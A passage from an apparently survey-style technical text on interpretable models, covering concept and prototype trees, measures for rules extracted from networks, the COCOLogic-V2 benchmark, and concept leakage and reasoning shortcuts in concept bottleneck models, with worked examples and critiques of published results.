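weight of the left branch = log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), limited to at most 1

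Here a match goes to the left. The logarithm is essentially ProtoPNet's similarity score, which can exceed 1, so Du and colleagues cap it at 1. The weight reaches this cap when d² falls to about 0.58. Moving even closer to the prototype doesn't change the weight, so the gradient is zero. (Their step-by-step version uses d instead of d², with the same threshold.) ProtoTree's exp(−d) has no such flat region.

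ST-Tree's path explains less of the prediction than ProtoTree's does, for two reasons:

- An attention module transforms the patches before they reach each child. A prototype lower down is therefore compared with features that depend on the route so far.
- The leaves do not store fixed class probabilities. Each leaf computes scores from the patches it receives and adds the transformer's own class scores. Two recordings can follow the same path and get different labels, and the transformer can outvote the tree.

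Across ten datasets, ST-Tree's average accuracy was 78.9%, just ahead of the best competitor's 78.3%. Without the tree, its average was 73.9%. About three quarters of this 5-point gain comes from three datasets with only 15, 15 and 74 test recordings. On one of them, the tree led to only one more correct classification. On the other seven datasets, the average gain was 1.6 points.

### Routing by weighted concepts

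A tree can also route by named concepts. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, start from CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. They leave CLIP unchanged and build the tree in three steps:

1. Average the image vectors of each class and repeatedly merge the closest classes into a tree. Then remove nodes whose branches are hard to tell apart.
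2. Ask a language model to name each internal node after the classes below it.
3. Collect phrases that a language model has proposed for those classes, such as "pointed ears", and keep a small set of useful ones for each node.

The cosine similarity between the image and a phrase serves as the concept's value. At node v, the branch weights are

softmax(concept values · W_v / T_v)

where W_v holds learned weights for each concept and branch, and T_v is a learned temperature. A class score is the product of the branch weights on its path, multiplied by a learned correction for the class.

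Wang and Paschke compare this with flat models, in which every concept can influence every class directly. All the concept-based models had the same number of concepts, 400 for CUB and 60 for CIFAR-10. "Concepts used" is the average number that contribute to predicting a class. LaBo is a flat model whose concepts are phrases from a language model, and the linear probe classifies CLIP's vectors without any concepts.

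| Model | CUB accuracy | Concepts used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.68% | – | 94.59% | – |
| LaBo | 65.13% | 358 | 90.93% | 58 |
| Concept Flow Model | 65.68% | 109 | 91.59% | 7 |
| Flat model, random phrases | 52.23% | 344 | 89.20% | 57 |
| Concept Flow Model, random phrases | 47.08% | 105 | 76.46% | 7 |

The tree matches the flat model's accuracy with far fewer concepts per class. The rows with random phrases test for leakage. A phrase such as "river bright stone" has no bearing on whether a picture shows a cat or a truck, so a model that scores well with such phrases must be extracting other information from CLIP's vectors. The tree makes this harder because each node has only a few phrases, but does not prevent it, since accuracies of 76% on ten classes and 47% on 200 are far above chance. When Wang and Paschke gave every node as many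 random phrases as the whole flat model had, the tree and the flat model performed about equally well.

The loss of accuracy compared with the linear probe comes from the concepts, not the tree. When Wang and Paschke kept the tree but routed directly on CLIP's vectors, much as a Neural-Backed Decision Tree would, accuracy on CUB was 72.14%, nearly the same as the linear probe's 72.40% in that test. The tree's structure also matters, since grouping the species at random lowered accuracy on CUB from 65.79% to 60.44%.

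These trees are much flatter than a ProtoTree. In the comparison above, each has four internal nodes. A tree with four internal nodes and 200 species has 203 branches, or about 51 per node, so a typical step chooses among dozens of options by weighing dozens of concepts. Deeper trees would make each step simpler, but when the total number of concepts was fixed, they were less accurate because each node had fewer concepts.

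A step in a Concept Flow Model is a weighted sum, so no single match is necessary, as in ProtoPNet. The path is therefore a sequence of categories and can't be written as a conjunction of concepts.

The categories and concepts can also be wrong. In one example, the model correctly identified a belted kingfisher, but did so through the category "Songbirds & Passerines", which does not include kingfishers. It also activated the concept "orange streaks", though the bird in the photograph had none. Wang and Paschke suspect that CLIP matches a phrase to the whole image without locating it in a particular region. A ProtoTree can at least show which image patch it matched.

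## Measuring how good an extracted rule is

A greedy ProtoTree's rule always matches the tree's prediction, but a rule extracted from a network can fail to match the network's prediction. It can also fail to match the true labels or the rule from another training run. Barbiero and colleagues evaluated the rules from their entropy-layer network with six measures, and Ciravegna and colleagues applied the same six to the ψ, μ and ReLU networks.

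### The six measures

Both groups train a network, extract a rule for each class, and apply the rules to examples that the network has not seen. They report:

- Model accuracy: the share of test examples that the network itself classifies correctly.
- Rule accuracy: how well the rules identify the true classes. Each class rule gets an F1 score, and the result is the mean over the classes.
- Fidelity: the share of test examples for which the rule and the network give the same answer.
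- Complexity: the number of literals in the rule after conversion to DNF.
- Consistency: how often the same concepts reappear in the rules from different training runs.
- Extraction time: the time it takes to train the model and extract the rules.

Suppose a network accepts 40 of 100 photographs as blackbirds, the rule accepts 41, and 38 photographs are in both groups. They disagree on 5 photographs, 2 that only the network accepts and 3 that only the rule accepts, so fidelity is 95%.

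Now suppose only 30 of the photographs show blackbirds and the rule accepts all of them. The F1 score is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the sum of the number of photographs the rule accepts and the number that belong to the class. Here it is 2 × 30 / (41 + 30), or about 0.85. The rule wrongly accepts 11 birds, and the network also accepts at least 8 of them. A rule that closely matches a poor network will therefore also be poor at recognising blackbirds.

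### Scores on the four datasets

The table shows fidelity in percent.

| Network | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST parity | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy layer | 79.11 | 90.90 | 99.63 | 99.86 |
| μ network | 88.37 | 94.73 | 99.83 | 95.21 |
| ReLU network | 75.62 | 96.36 | 99.85 | 89.28 |
| ψ network | 51.63 | 69.67 | 65.68 | 77.34 |

Decision trees and Bayesian rule lists always have 100% fidelity because they use their rules to make predictions. Barbiero and colleagues label their results "out-of-distribution fidelity", but the test examples are held-out parts of the same datasets. Fidelity on patients from another hospital could be lower.

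The ψ network shows why a model's accuracy is a poor way to judge the rules extracted from it. The network is 99.79% accurate at telling odd digits from even ones, but its rules match its answers in only 65.68% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of its conjunctions for "even" requires the picture to show a four, a nine, a six, a three and a zero at the same time.

The next table gives rule accuracy in percent, followed by the number of literals.

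| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST parity | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy layer | 66.9 / 3.5 | 89.9 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 50.0 | 95.2 / 3.7 |
| μ network | 71.8 / 15.8 | 88.2 / 9.1 | 99.7 / 80.5 | 93.7 / 14.7 |
| ψ network | 49.5 / 20.6 | 67.1 / 5.4 | 65.6 / 96.9 | 76.1 / 16.0 |
| Decision tree | 69.2 / 66.6 | 85.5 / 30.2 | 99.7 / 47.5 | 89.4 / 45.9 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 70.6 / 57.7 | 91.2 / 145.7 | 99.8 / 1,352.3 | 96.0 / 8.9 |

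The entropy layer's rules are by far the shortest on three of the four tasks, and their accuracy is at most 5 points below the best method's. In Barbiero and colleagues' own figures for MNIST, however, the decision tree has slightly fewer literals and slightly higher accuracy, which contradicts their claim that no competitor is ever both shorter and more accurate.

The comparison also favours the entropy layer a little. Barbiero and colleagues tuned its settings for both model accuracy and rule accuracy, but used default settings for the rule lists because tuning them would have taken too long. They limited the decision trees to five levels on most tasks but allowed 30 on CUB, which let a tree distinguish more than 32 species.

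Hyperparameters affect the extracted rules more than they affect the network's accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues tried 12 combinations of temperature and entropy weight on V-Dem. The network's accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, while rule accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 90.2% and average rule length from 1.6 to 3.3 literals.

Training the entropy-layer network and extracting its rules took between 23 seconds (MIMIC-II) and 172 seconds (CUB). Decision trees took between 0.06 and 8 seconds, so the network was 21 to 385 times slower, although Barbiero and colleagues describe it as only slightly slower. Three minutes is still short in practice. The ψ network needed about an hour on CUB, and the Bayesian rule lists about three days.

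### When high fidelity misleads

A rule can have high fidelity and still match the network poorly on a rare class. Suppose a network and a rule each accept 10 of 1,000 photographs, but only 5 are the same. They disagree on 10 photographs, so fidelity is 99%, although the rule misses half of what the network accepts. A rule that rejected everything would also score 99%. Barbiero and colleagues don't specify whether their 99.86% fidelity for birds counts whole species predictions or a yes-or-no answer for each species. For yes-or-no answers, always answering "no" would score about 99.5%.

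*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests an F-score for such cases, computed as if the network's answers were the true labels. The score is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.5 in the example with 1,000 photographs and 2 × 38 / (40 + 41), or about 0.94, in the blackbird example. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) averages this score over all classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Neither version reflects how serious a mistake is, a limitation that *DeforestVis* (2023) notes for accuracy-style fidelity. For intensive-care patients, for example, overlooking a likely death is usually worse than a false alarm.

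An average can also hide a group for which the rule fails. If 20 of the 100 birds are female and all five disagreements are about females, fidelity is 100% for males and 75% for females. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps like this in real data, and they were generally largest in a dataset with labels for five racial groups.

A rule's score also depends on the test examples. Suppose the network requires a yellow forehead and a black body, while the rule requires only the forehead. If every test bird with a yellow forehead also has a black body, the rule scores 100% despite the missing condition. If 20 of 100 test photographs show yellow warblers, which lack the black body, the same rule scores 80%.

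*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, the agreement between the rule's outputs and the model's, from internal fidelity, the agreement between their decision processes, and notes that the first does not guarantee the second. One way to estimate internal fidelity is to compare the rule's most important features with the model's. But concepts can have the same importance ranking in two formulas that combine them differently, for example one with AND and the other with OR.

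A fidelity score should be reported with the share of examples to which the rules apply, because requiring higher fidelity can reduce that share. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes a system in which the user sets a minimum fidelity for every rule. Raising the minimum made the rules longer, and each rule covered fewer examples. As the minimum approached 90%, the share of examples covered by at least one rule fell sharply on all the datasets tested.

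### Short rules and the limit of nine

Barbiero and colleagues extracted these two rules from one network trained on intensive-care records:

recovers ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer

does not recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day 1)

Each rule has only three literals, but the two can't both be right. An elderly patient with an abnormal fluid intake and none of the three diseases satisfies both rules, while a young stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither. None of the six measures directly tests whether the rules for different classes contradict each other, so such conflicts appear only as lower accuracy or fidelity.

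A count of literals also depends on how someone writes the rule. The entropy layer's rule for even digits has 50 literals, while one of the μ network's best rules has five:

even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine

The short and long rules agree on every picture in which the image network recognises exactly one digit. When it recognises none, the short rule gives "even" and the long one does not. Both rules are easy to understand because each amounts to a list of the even or odd digits.

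Barbiero and colleagues draw a line on their results chart at nine literals, as the most that laypeople can handle. They cite three papers on human memory to support this limit but did not test any readers themselves. Nine is the upper end of "seven, plus or minus two", the range in the title of George Miller's 1956 paper. They also cite Nelson Cowan's 2001 paper, which has the number four in its title and is framed as a reconsideration of memory capacity.

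Memory research is an uncertain guide to how people read rules. Readers can look back at a printed rule, so they do not have to hold every literal in mind, and they can group literals, as with the odd digits above. However, four literals with nested negations may be harder to follow than ten plain ones. The cutoff at nine is a reasonable guess, but only a test with readers could show where comprehension fails.

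### Consistency between training runs

People may hesitate to rely on a rule that changes whenever someone retrains the network on slightly different data. The table shows consistency in percent.

| Method | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST parity | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy layer | 28.75 | 46.25 | 100.00 | 35.52 |
| ψ network | 27.62 | 38.00 | 96.00 | 41.43 |
| μ network | 71.43 | 41.67 | 100.00 | 76.92 |
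| ReLU network | 53.75 | 64.62 | 100.00 | 44.17 |
| Decision tree | 40.49 | 72.00 | 41.67 | 21.47 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 30.48 | 73.33 | 100.00 | 42.86 |

Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy layer with the ψ network, trees and rule lists, and concluded that the rule lists were the most consistent, "closely followed" by their own method. On V-Dem, however, the rule lists beat the entropy layer by 27 points, and the decision tree also does far better than it. The entropy layer comes third on every dataset except MNIST, where it ties for first. It ranks second only when the scores are averaged over all four datasets, with 53% against 62% for the rule lists. Ciravegna and colleagues are more cautious and report no dominant method.

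The perfect score on MNIST is also less impressive than it seems, because the entropy layer's rules there contain all ten digits in every run, which leaves no room for the choice of concepts to vary.

Neither group gives an exact formula for consistency. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction* uses the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one run's rule uses "yellow forehead" and "black body" and another's uses "yellow forehead" and "black throat", the coefficient is 1/3.

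Any such count ignores how the rule combines its concepts. "Yellow forehead ∧ black body" and "yellow forehead ∨ black body" get a perfect score of 1, although they give different answers for every bird with just one of the two traits. The two rules for even digits almost always give the same answer but score only 0.5, because the short one includes five digits and the long one all ten. A better test would apply the rules from two runs to the same examples and count how often the rules give the same answer.

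Low consistency can come from the data rather than a fault in the method. Many of V-Dem's political indices overlap, so rules about different indices may describe the same countries equally well. Still, when consistency is low, a reader should not treat the concepts in a single run's rule as the ones that matter.

### Images that narrowly break a rule

An extracted rule can agree perfectly with its network even when both are wrong in the same way. Detecting this requires a task whose correct rule is known and test images that violate that rule in a single respect. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

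They wrote ten rules about the objects in a picture. "Signal and Ride" requires a traffic light and one of bicycle, bus or train. "Herd Alone" requires at least two cows, two elephants or two sheep, and no person. "Three of a Kind" requires exactly three bowls or exactly three cups.

To find difficult images, Steinmann and colleagues convert each rule to DNF and take its conjunctions one at a time. Each conjunction describes one way to satisfy the rule, which they call a positive variant. Flipping one literal, or changing a required number of objects, gives a near-boundary type if the result breaks the rule. "Double Serving" requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza:

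| Bottle | Cup | Pizza | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | positive variant |
| yes | no | yes | positive variant |
| no | yes | yes | positive variant |
| yes | no | no | near-boundary |
| no | yes | no | near-boundary |
| no | no | yes | near-boundary |
| yes | yes | yes | near-boundary |
| no | no | no | far from the boundary |

The dataset has 25,000 training images and 3,500 test images. Steinmann and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with several sources of concepts, the Deep Concept Reasoner, and an ordinary network. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on images that satisfy a rule and one on images that do not. All scores are percentages averaged over the ten rules, and random guessing would give 50.

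| Source of concepts | f | Balanced accuracy | Near-boundary | Positive variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | linear | 94.0 | 44.1 | 96.0 |
| True object labels | multi-layer | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| Pretrained object detector | multi-layer | 92.1 | 48.5 | 92.9 |
| Network trained on object labels | multi-layer | 86.7 | 32.9 | 90.9 |
| CLIP | multi-layer | 86.5 | 27.1 | 92.2 |
| Object-centric bottleneck | multi-layer | 86.2 | 31.3 | 90.4 |
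| Deep Concept Reasoner | generated rules | 82.3 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
| None (ordinary network) | – | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 |

Every model has a balanced accuracy above 80%, but only the multi-layer f with true object labels does better than guessing on near-boundary images. Several models do much worse than guessing, because these images contain most of the objects that usually go with a "yes". A linear f fails even with perfect concepts, since a weighted sum can't express "exactly two". The Deep Concept Reasoner can express such rules, but its input concepts were noisy. It also rejected more of the correct images than any other model, which may explain part of its near-boundary score.

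Suppose a network answers "yes" to "Double Serving" whenever it detects at least one of the three objects, and someone extracts exactly that rule. Fidelity is 100%. Accuracy is also 100% on the positive variants and on images with none of the objects, but 0% on the near-boundary images. The near-boundary score measures whether the network has learned the intended rule, which fidelity cannot show because it only compares the extracted rule with the network.

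The test has weaknesses. Its near-boundary cases are close to the rule in logic but not necessarily in appearance. For example, flipping "dog" in "dog ∧ ¬car" gives "neither dog nor car", which describes most photographs. The score for a rule is the average over its near-boundary types, and some types have only three test images. The published counts also need correcting, since they list 4,307 test images for one type in a test set of 3,500. A model could also pass without using the rule, for example by using water to recognise "Surf Trip", which requires equal numbers of people and surfboards.

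In a second version, models had to learn each rule from 8 correct and 16 incorrect images. Steinmann and colleagues also gave these images to general vision-language models, which stated a rule and then applied it to 40 new images. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%, compared with 62.8% for the best bottleneck model. All three have since had stronger successors. Claude found the exact rule for "Signal and Ride" but only a vaguer pattern for "Double Serving". A program-search method reached 89.2% when it received the true object labels and 72.3% when a vision-language model had to find the objects, so recognizing the objects accounted for much of the difficulty.

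### Can a formula define interpretability?

The measures so far test particular rules without defining what makes a model interpretable. Fioravanti and colleagues' coherence condition is a formal definition of one aspect, whether rounding the inputs preserves the rounded output. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, attempt a general definition. They start from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and require three things of a model:

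1. Its concepts must change in the same direction as the user's. If the user judges one forehead yellower than another, the model must give it a higher value.
2. Its output must stay the same whenever all the concepts stay the same.
3. It must combine the concepts with a type of function that the user can follow.

Each requirement comes with a formula that equals zero when the model meets it. The first formula adds a penalty for each pair of inputs that the model puts in the wrong order, so it needs human judgements or a known order to compare against. In one test, Barbiero and colleagues made a handwritten digit gradually redder and asked vision-language models which of two copies was redder. Two of the models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. For one of these two, assigning each image to the nearest of several prototypes, sorted by redness, restored the correct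 order without retraining.

The formula for the second requirement compares the directions in which small changes to the input affect the concepts and the output:

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / r

Q_c and Q_f hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions for the concepts and the output, respectively, r is the number of vectors in Q_f, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the only concept is x₁. The violation is 0 if the output is also x₁ and 1 if the output is x₂. If the output is x₁ + x₂, its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the violation is 1 − 0.71², or about 0.5.

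Barbiero and colleagues computed this violation for large language models. For Qwen2.5, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, the violation was above 0.8, so the answer depended largely on information outside the written reasoning. For Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 supervised concepts, it fell below 0.1 once the calculation included the 500 most active concepts. These scores are apparently square roots of the formula's values, because the published curve follows √(1 − K/16) when K of 16 active concepts are included, whereas the formula gives 1 − K/16.

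The second requirement therefore yields a number, but it can mislead because adding concepts can only lower it. In the example with two inputs, any second concept that depends on x₂ brings the violation to 0 for every output, whether or not a person understands that concept. The formula also fails for a rule over rounded concepts. Small changes to the input almost never change such a rule's answer, so Q_f is empty and r is zero.

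Barbiero and colleagues also rate dozens of existing models on these requirements by examining their designs. They credit the Concept-Based Memory Reasoner with meeting the second requirement, although its selector can change the answer while every concept value stays the same.

To apply the third requirement, someone must first choose the permitted type of function. If the user can follow only linear functions, the formula measures curvature, so it gives 0 for an output equal to the concept c and 2 for an output of c². Decision trees and logical rules belong to a different type, functions that are constant within regions. Barbiero and colleagues observe that nobody could follow a rule with a thousand conditions, but their theory does not set a limit. They leave such choices to user studies and treat the formulas as objective only after someone has made those choices.

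## Whether concepts and prototypes mean what they appear to mean

A rule can agree with its network on every photograph and still mislead the reader, because "red throat" in the rule is only a name for a number. Fidelity can't show whether that number follows the colour of throats. Three different failures can separate the name from the number:

- Leakage: the value for "red throat" is 0.95 in one species and 0.70 in another. Both round to "true", but the exact number also reveals the species.
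- Reasoning shortcut: a network that sorts digits into even and odd labels every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4. All its answers are correct, and so is its rule.
- Mismatched prototype: the network displays a red throat as the patch that matched, but the match depended on the wing or the background.

### Measuring leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Concept accuracy can't detect this, because the rounded value of "young" may still be correct for every person.

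Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

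In an invented example, two species are equally common, and each has a red throat in half its photographs. The network gives "red throat" these values:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Throat is red | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Throat is not red | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The true concept doesn't help tell the species apart, so I(c, y) is 0. The predicted value identifies the species every time, so I(ĉ, y) equals H(y), which is one bit. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum, even though concept accuracy is 100%. If the network rounds the values at 0.5, CTL drops to 0.

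Another score, interconcept leakage (ICL), is based on the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is above zero when two predicted concepts contain more information about each other than their true values do.

Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with how well models perform when true concept values replace the predicted ones. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes, they trained two models jointly, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When given true concept values, the λ = 0.1 model did as well as an f trained on true values from the start. The λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short, and its CTL and ICL were higher. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

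A score near zero does not prove that the concepts are free of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a Concept Embedding Model and 0.002 for ECBM, but ECBM scores so low only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The scores can also miss information that several concepts carry together. For example, if two rounded concept values each look random but their XOR gives the species, CTL and ICL are both zero. Estimates can also be unstable. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports synthetic experiments in which the stability of a related measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

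### What makes a model leak

Joint training favors any concept value that helps f predict the label, whether or not the value matches the concept's name. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the concept loss had a low weight and when concept values could carry more information than a yes or no. When they removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true relation between concepts and label was not linear, a linear f leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons.

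Concept embeddings leave the most room for leakage. Parisini and colleagues note that Concept Embedding Models keep almost the same accuracy on CUB with 90% of the concepts removed. Good results after corrections don't rule out leakage in these models either, because training often replaces predicted concepts with true ones at random. This teaches the network to store extra label information in whichever vector a correct intervention will select. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on three other datasets.

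*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of how much leakage can contribute. It compares models that pass rounded concept values to f with models that pass soft values or embeddings. PartImageNet and Pascal-Part label the parts of objects.

| Dataset | Rounded values | Soft values or embeddings | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
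| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given their true values reaches about 12% accuracy. The soft models score at least 59 points higher, and that difference must come from information that the concept labels don't contain. Yet concept accuracy was 98% or 99% for every model.

Alshami and colleagues suggest that accurate concepts limit leakage, but total leakage can be large even when the average score per concept is small. If the 158 classes are equally common, the label has about 7.3 bits of entropy. An average CTL of 0.05 then means about 0.37 extra bits per concept, so 40 concepts could together carry 14.6 extra bits, twice the number needed to identify the class.

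### Whether thresholds or logical rules remove it

Rounding reduces leakage, and Alshami and colleagues measured almost none in the models that use it, but the training scheme also matters. Parisini and colleagues define a hard model as one that rounds its concepts and trains g and f independently. Such a model has no leakage because the label never influences g. If g and f are trained jointly, each rounded concept can still carry one bit of information about the label, and training can change which photographs count as "red throat" to improve label prediction. This probably explains why other researchers report leakage in hard models.

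A logical rule is no protection if it takes soft values. Suppose the rule for species A is red throat ∧ black wing, and "black wing" is 0.7 for every bird. With the throat values from the table above, two birds with red throats get these results:

| Version of AND | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.65 | 0.40 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, product and Łukasiewicz logic accept the first bird and reject the second, although both concepts round to "true" for both birds. Gödel logic accepts both birds at this cut-off, but it would also distinguish them if "black wing" were 0.95 and the cut-off 0.8. The LogicCBM, which did much better on CUB with predicted concept values than with the true labels, may have benefited from such differences in concept values.

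A logical f removes one cause of leakage if it can express the task's rule. A linear f can't represent "exactly two of these objects", so joint training may push the missing part of the rule into the concept values. The tree in a Concept Flow Model gives each node only a few concepts, which also reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

The accuracy lost to rounding depends on the concept set. The loss was almost zero on CUB but more than 60 points on PartImageNet, because the PartImageNet concepts were not sufficient for the task. In such a case, the honest choices are to add concepts or accept lower accuracy.

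### Penalising information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage without rounding. They add a penalty to training:

total loss = label loss + concept loss + β·I(X; C)

I(X; C) is the information that the concept values C contain about the input X. The first two terms train the network to keep the information it needs, and the penalty is meant to remove the rest. Galliamov and colleagues test one version that estimates I(X; C) directly and another that replaces it with a bound. The table shows results for the direct version, without and with the penalty. The aPY dataset contains everyday objects, and AR-CBM is a model that predicts concepts one after another.

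| Model | CUB accuracy | AwA2 accuracy | aPY accuracy | OIS on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 79.7 → 86.0 | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | – | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 | 3.90 → 2.72 |

Accuracy improves on CUB and aPY but falls slightly on AwA2, so the claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong.

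The evidence on leakage is weaker. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures how well small networks can predict each true concept from the value of another concept, compared with what the true values allow. It does not measure leakage about the label. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS is well above zero even for hard, independently trained models and varies widely when repeated on the same model. In the table, too, the hard independent model scores 3.77 and the penalised soft model 2.00, although the hard model should have no leakage. OIS must therefore also measure something other than leakage.

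Two further results cast doubt on whether the penalty works as intended. Galliamov and colleagues found that the penalised models held more information about the input than ordinary bottleneck models, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. Their tests of six values of β were inconclusive.

Tests in which concepts are corrected by hand offer better support. With the penalty, the soft joint model's accuracy, averaged over the number of concept groups corrected, rose from 54.4% to 64.6% on CUB and from 84.8% to 92.2% on AwA2. However, the CUB average is inconsistent with Galliamov and colleagues' report that accuracy rises with every corrected group, because accuracy that starts at 72.6% and rises can't average 64.6%. The penalty looks useful for accuracy, but showing that it reduces leakage would require measuring CTL.

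### Why correct labels do not fix the meanings

A model can have no leakage and still give its concepts the wrong meanings. Suppose someone gives a network the correct rule, "even ↔ 0 ∨ 2 ∨ 4 ∨ 6 ∨ 8", and trains it on pictures of digits labelled only "even" or "odd". The network answers correctly as long as it maps each even digit to an even digit and each odd digit to an odd one. There are 5⁵ × 5⁵, or about 9.8 million, such mappings, and only one is right, but they all have the same training loss.

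Training a network on sums narrows down how it can read each digit but may not ensure that it reads them correctly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a dataset in which the only pairs are 0 + 6 and 2 + 8. A network can read 0 and 6 both as 3, and 2 and 8 both as 5, and still get every sum right, because 3 + 3 = 6 and 5 + 5 = 10. In total, 7 × 9 = 63 ways of reading the four digits give the right sums.

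The mistake appears only when the network is given a new combination of digits. Shown 0 and 2, it reads them as 3 and 5 and answers 8. Training on 0 + 0 and 2 + 2 would have prevented this, because the sum of two equal digits determines the digit. Shortcuts therefore depend on the data as much as on the rule, and more images of the original training pairs would not help.

Models that learn their own rules have even more freedom in what their concepts can mean. If nobody labels the concepts, a network can swap "red throat" with "blue throat" and make the same swap in the rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory of shortcuts to such models and derive conditions under which the data determine both the concepts and the rule. They find that existing methods often fail to meet these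 conditions, even with several remedies combined.

### Anchoring concepts to a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use prototypes to set the meanings of concepts. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, theirs have names from the start, because each is the average vector of a few examples that a person has labelled. The probability of a concept for a new input is a softmax over the negative squared distances to the prototypes. If an image lies at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the prototypes for the digits 3, 5 and 8, and far from the rest, the probabilities of those digits are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

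The network then trains on the labelled examples and the rule together. The correction for an unlabelled image depends on whether the answer satisfies the rule, as in an ordinary network, but also on how close the image already is to each prototype. In one example, the image shows a dog, and the rule classifies animals as mammals, birds or fish. The sizes of the corrections are about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". An ordinary network with the same loss would correct all four by about 1.0.

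The tests used three tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network adds two digits but sees only some pairs in training. In Kand-Logic, it decides whether coloured shapes form a pattern. In BDD-OIA, it chooses an action for a driving scene, such as stopping, and the concepts are 21 possible reasons for the action. The table shows the F1 score for the concepts when DeepProbLog, the logic language described earlier, applies the rules. "Pretraining" means the network first learned from the labelled examples in the ordinary way, with over 150 altered copies added in the first two tasks.

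| Task | Labelled examples | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image per digit was enough to recover the meanings, and using these images for prototypes worked far better than using them for pretraining. On Kand-Logic, nearly all of the gain came from the labels. The method did not solve the driving task, where it scored only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15 that was larger than the improvement. That task also required a yes-or-no label for each of 21 reasons in each of 126 scenes, or 2,646 labels in total.

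Every concept needs at least one example. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave no examples for one Kand-Logic concept, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and with two such concepts it fell to 0.42. They also prove that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of the concept. However, the proof assumes that all images of a concept already lie closest to the same prototype, which is hard to achieve on real driving scenes.

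### Searching among the answers that fit

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, keep the labelled prototypes but change how the rule enters training. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. Before training, a program generates concept assignments that satisfy the rules and stores them.
2. For each training example, the method picks several stored assignments that give the correct label.
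3. It scores each one by how well the images match the prototypes of the assigned concepts.
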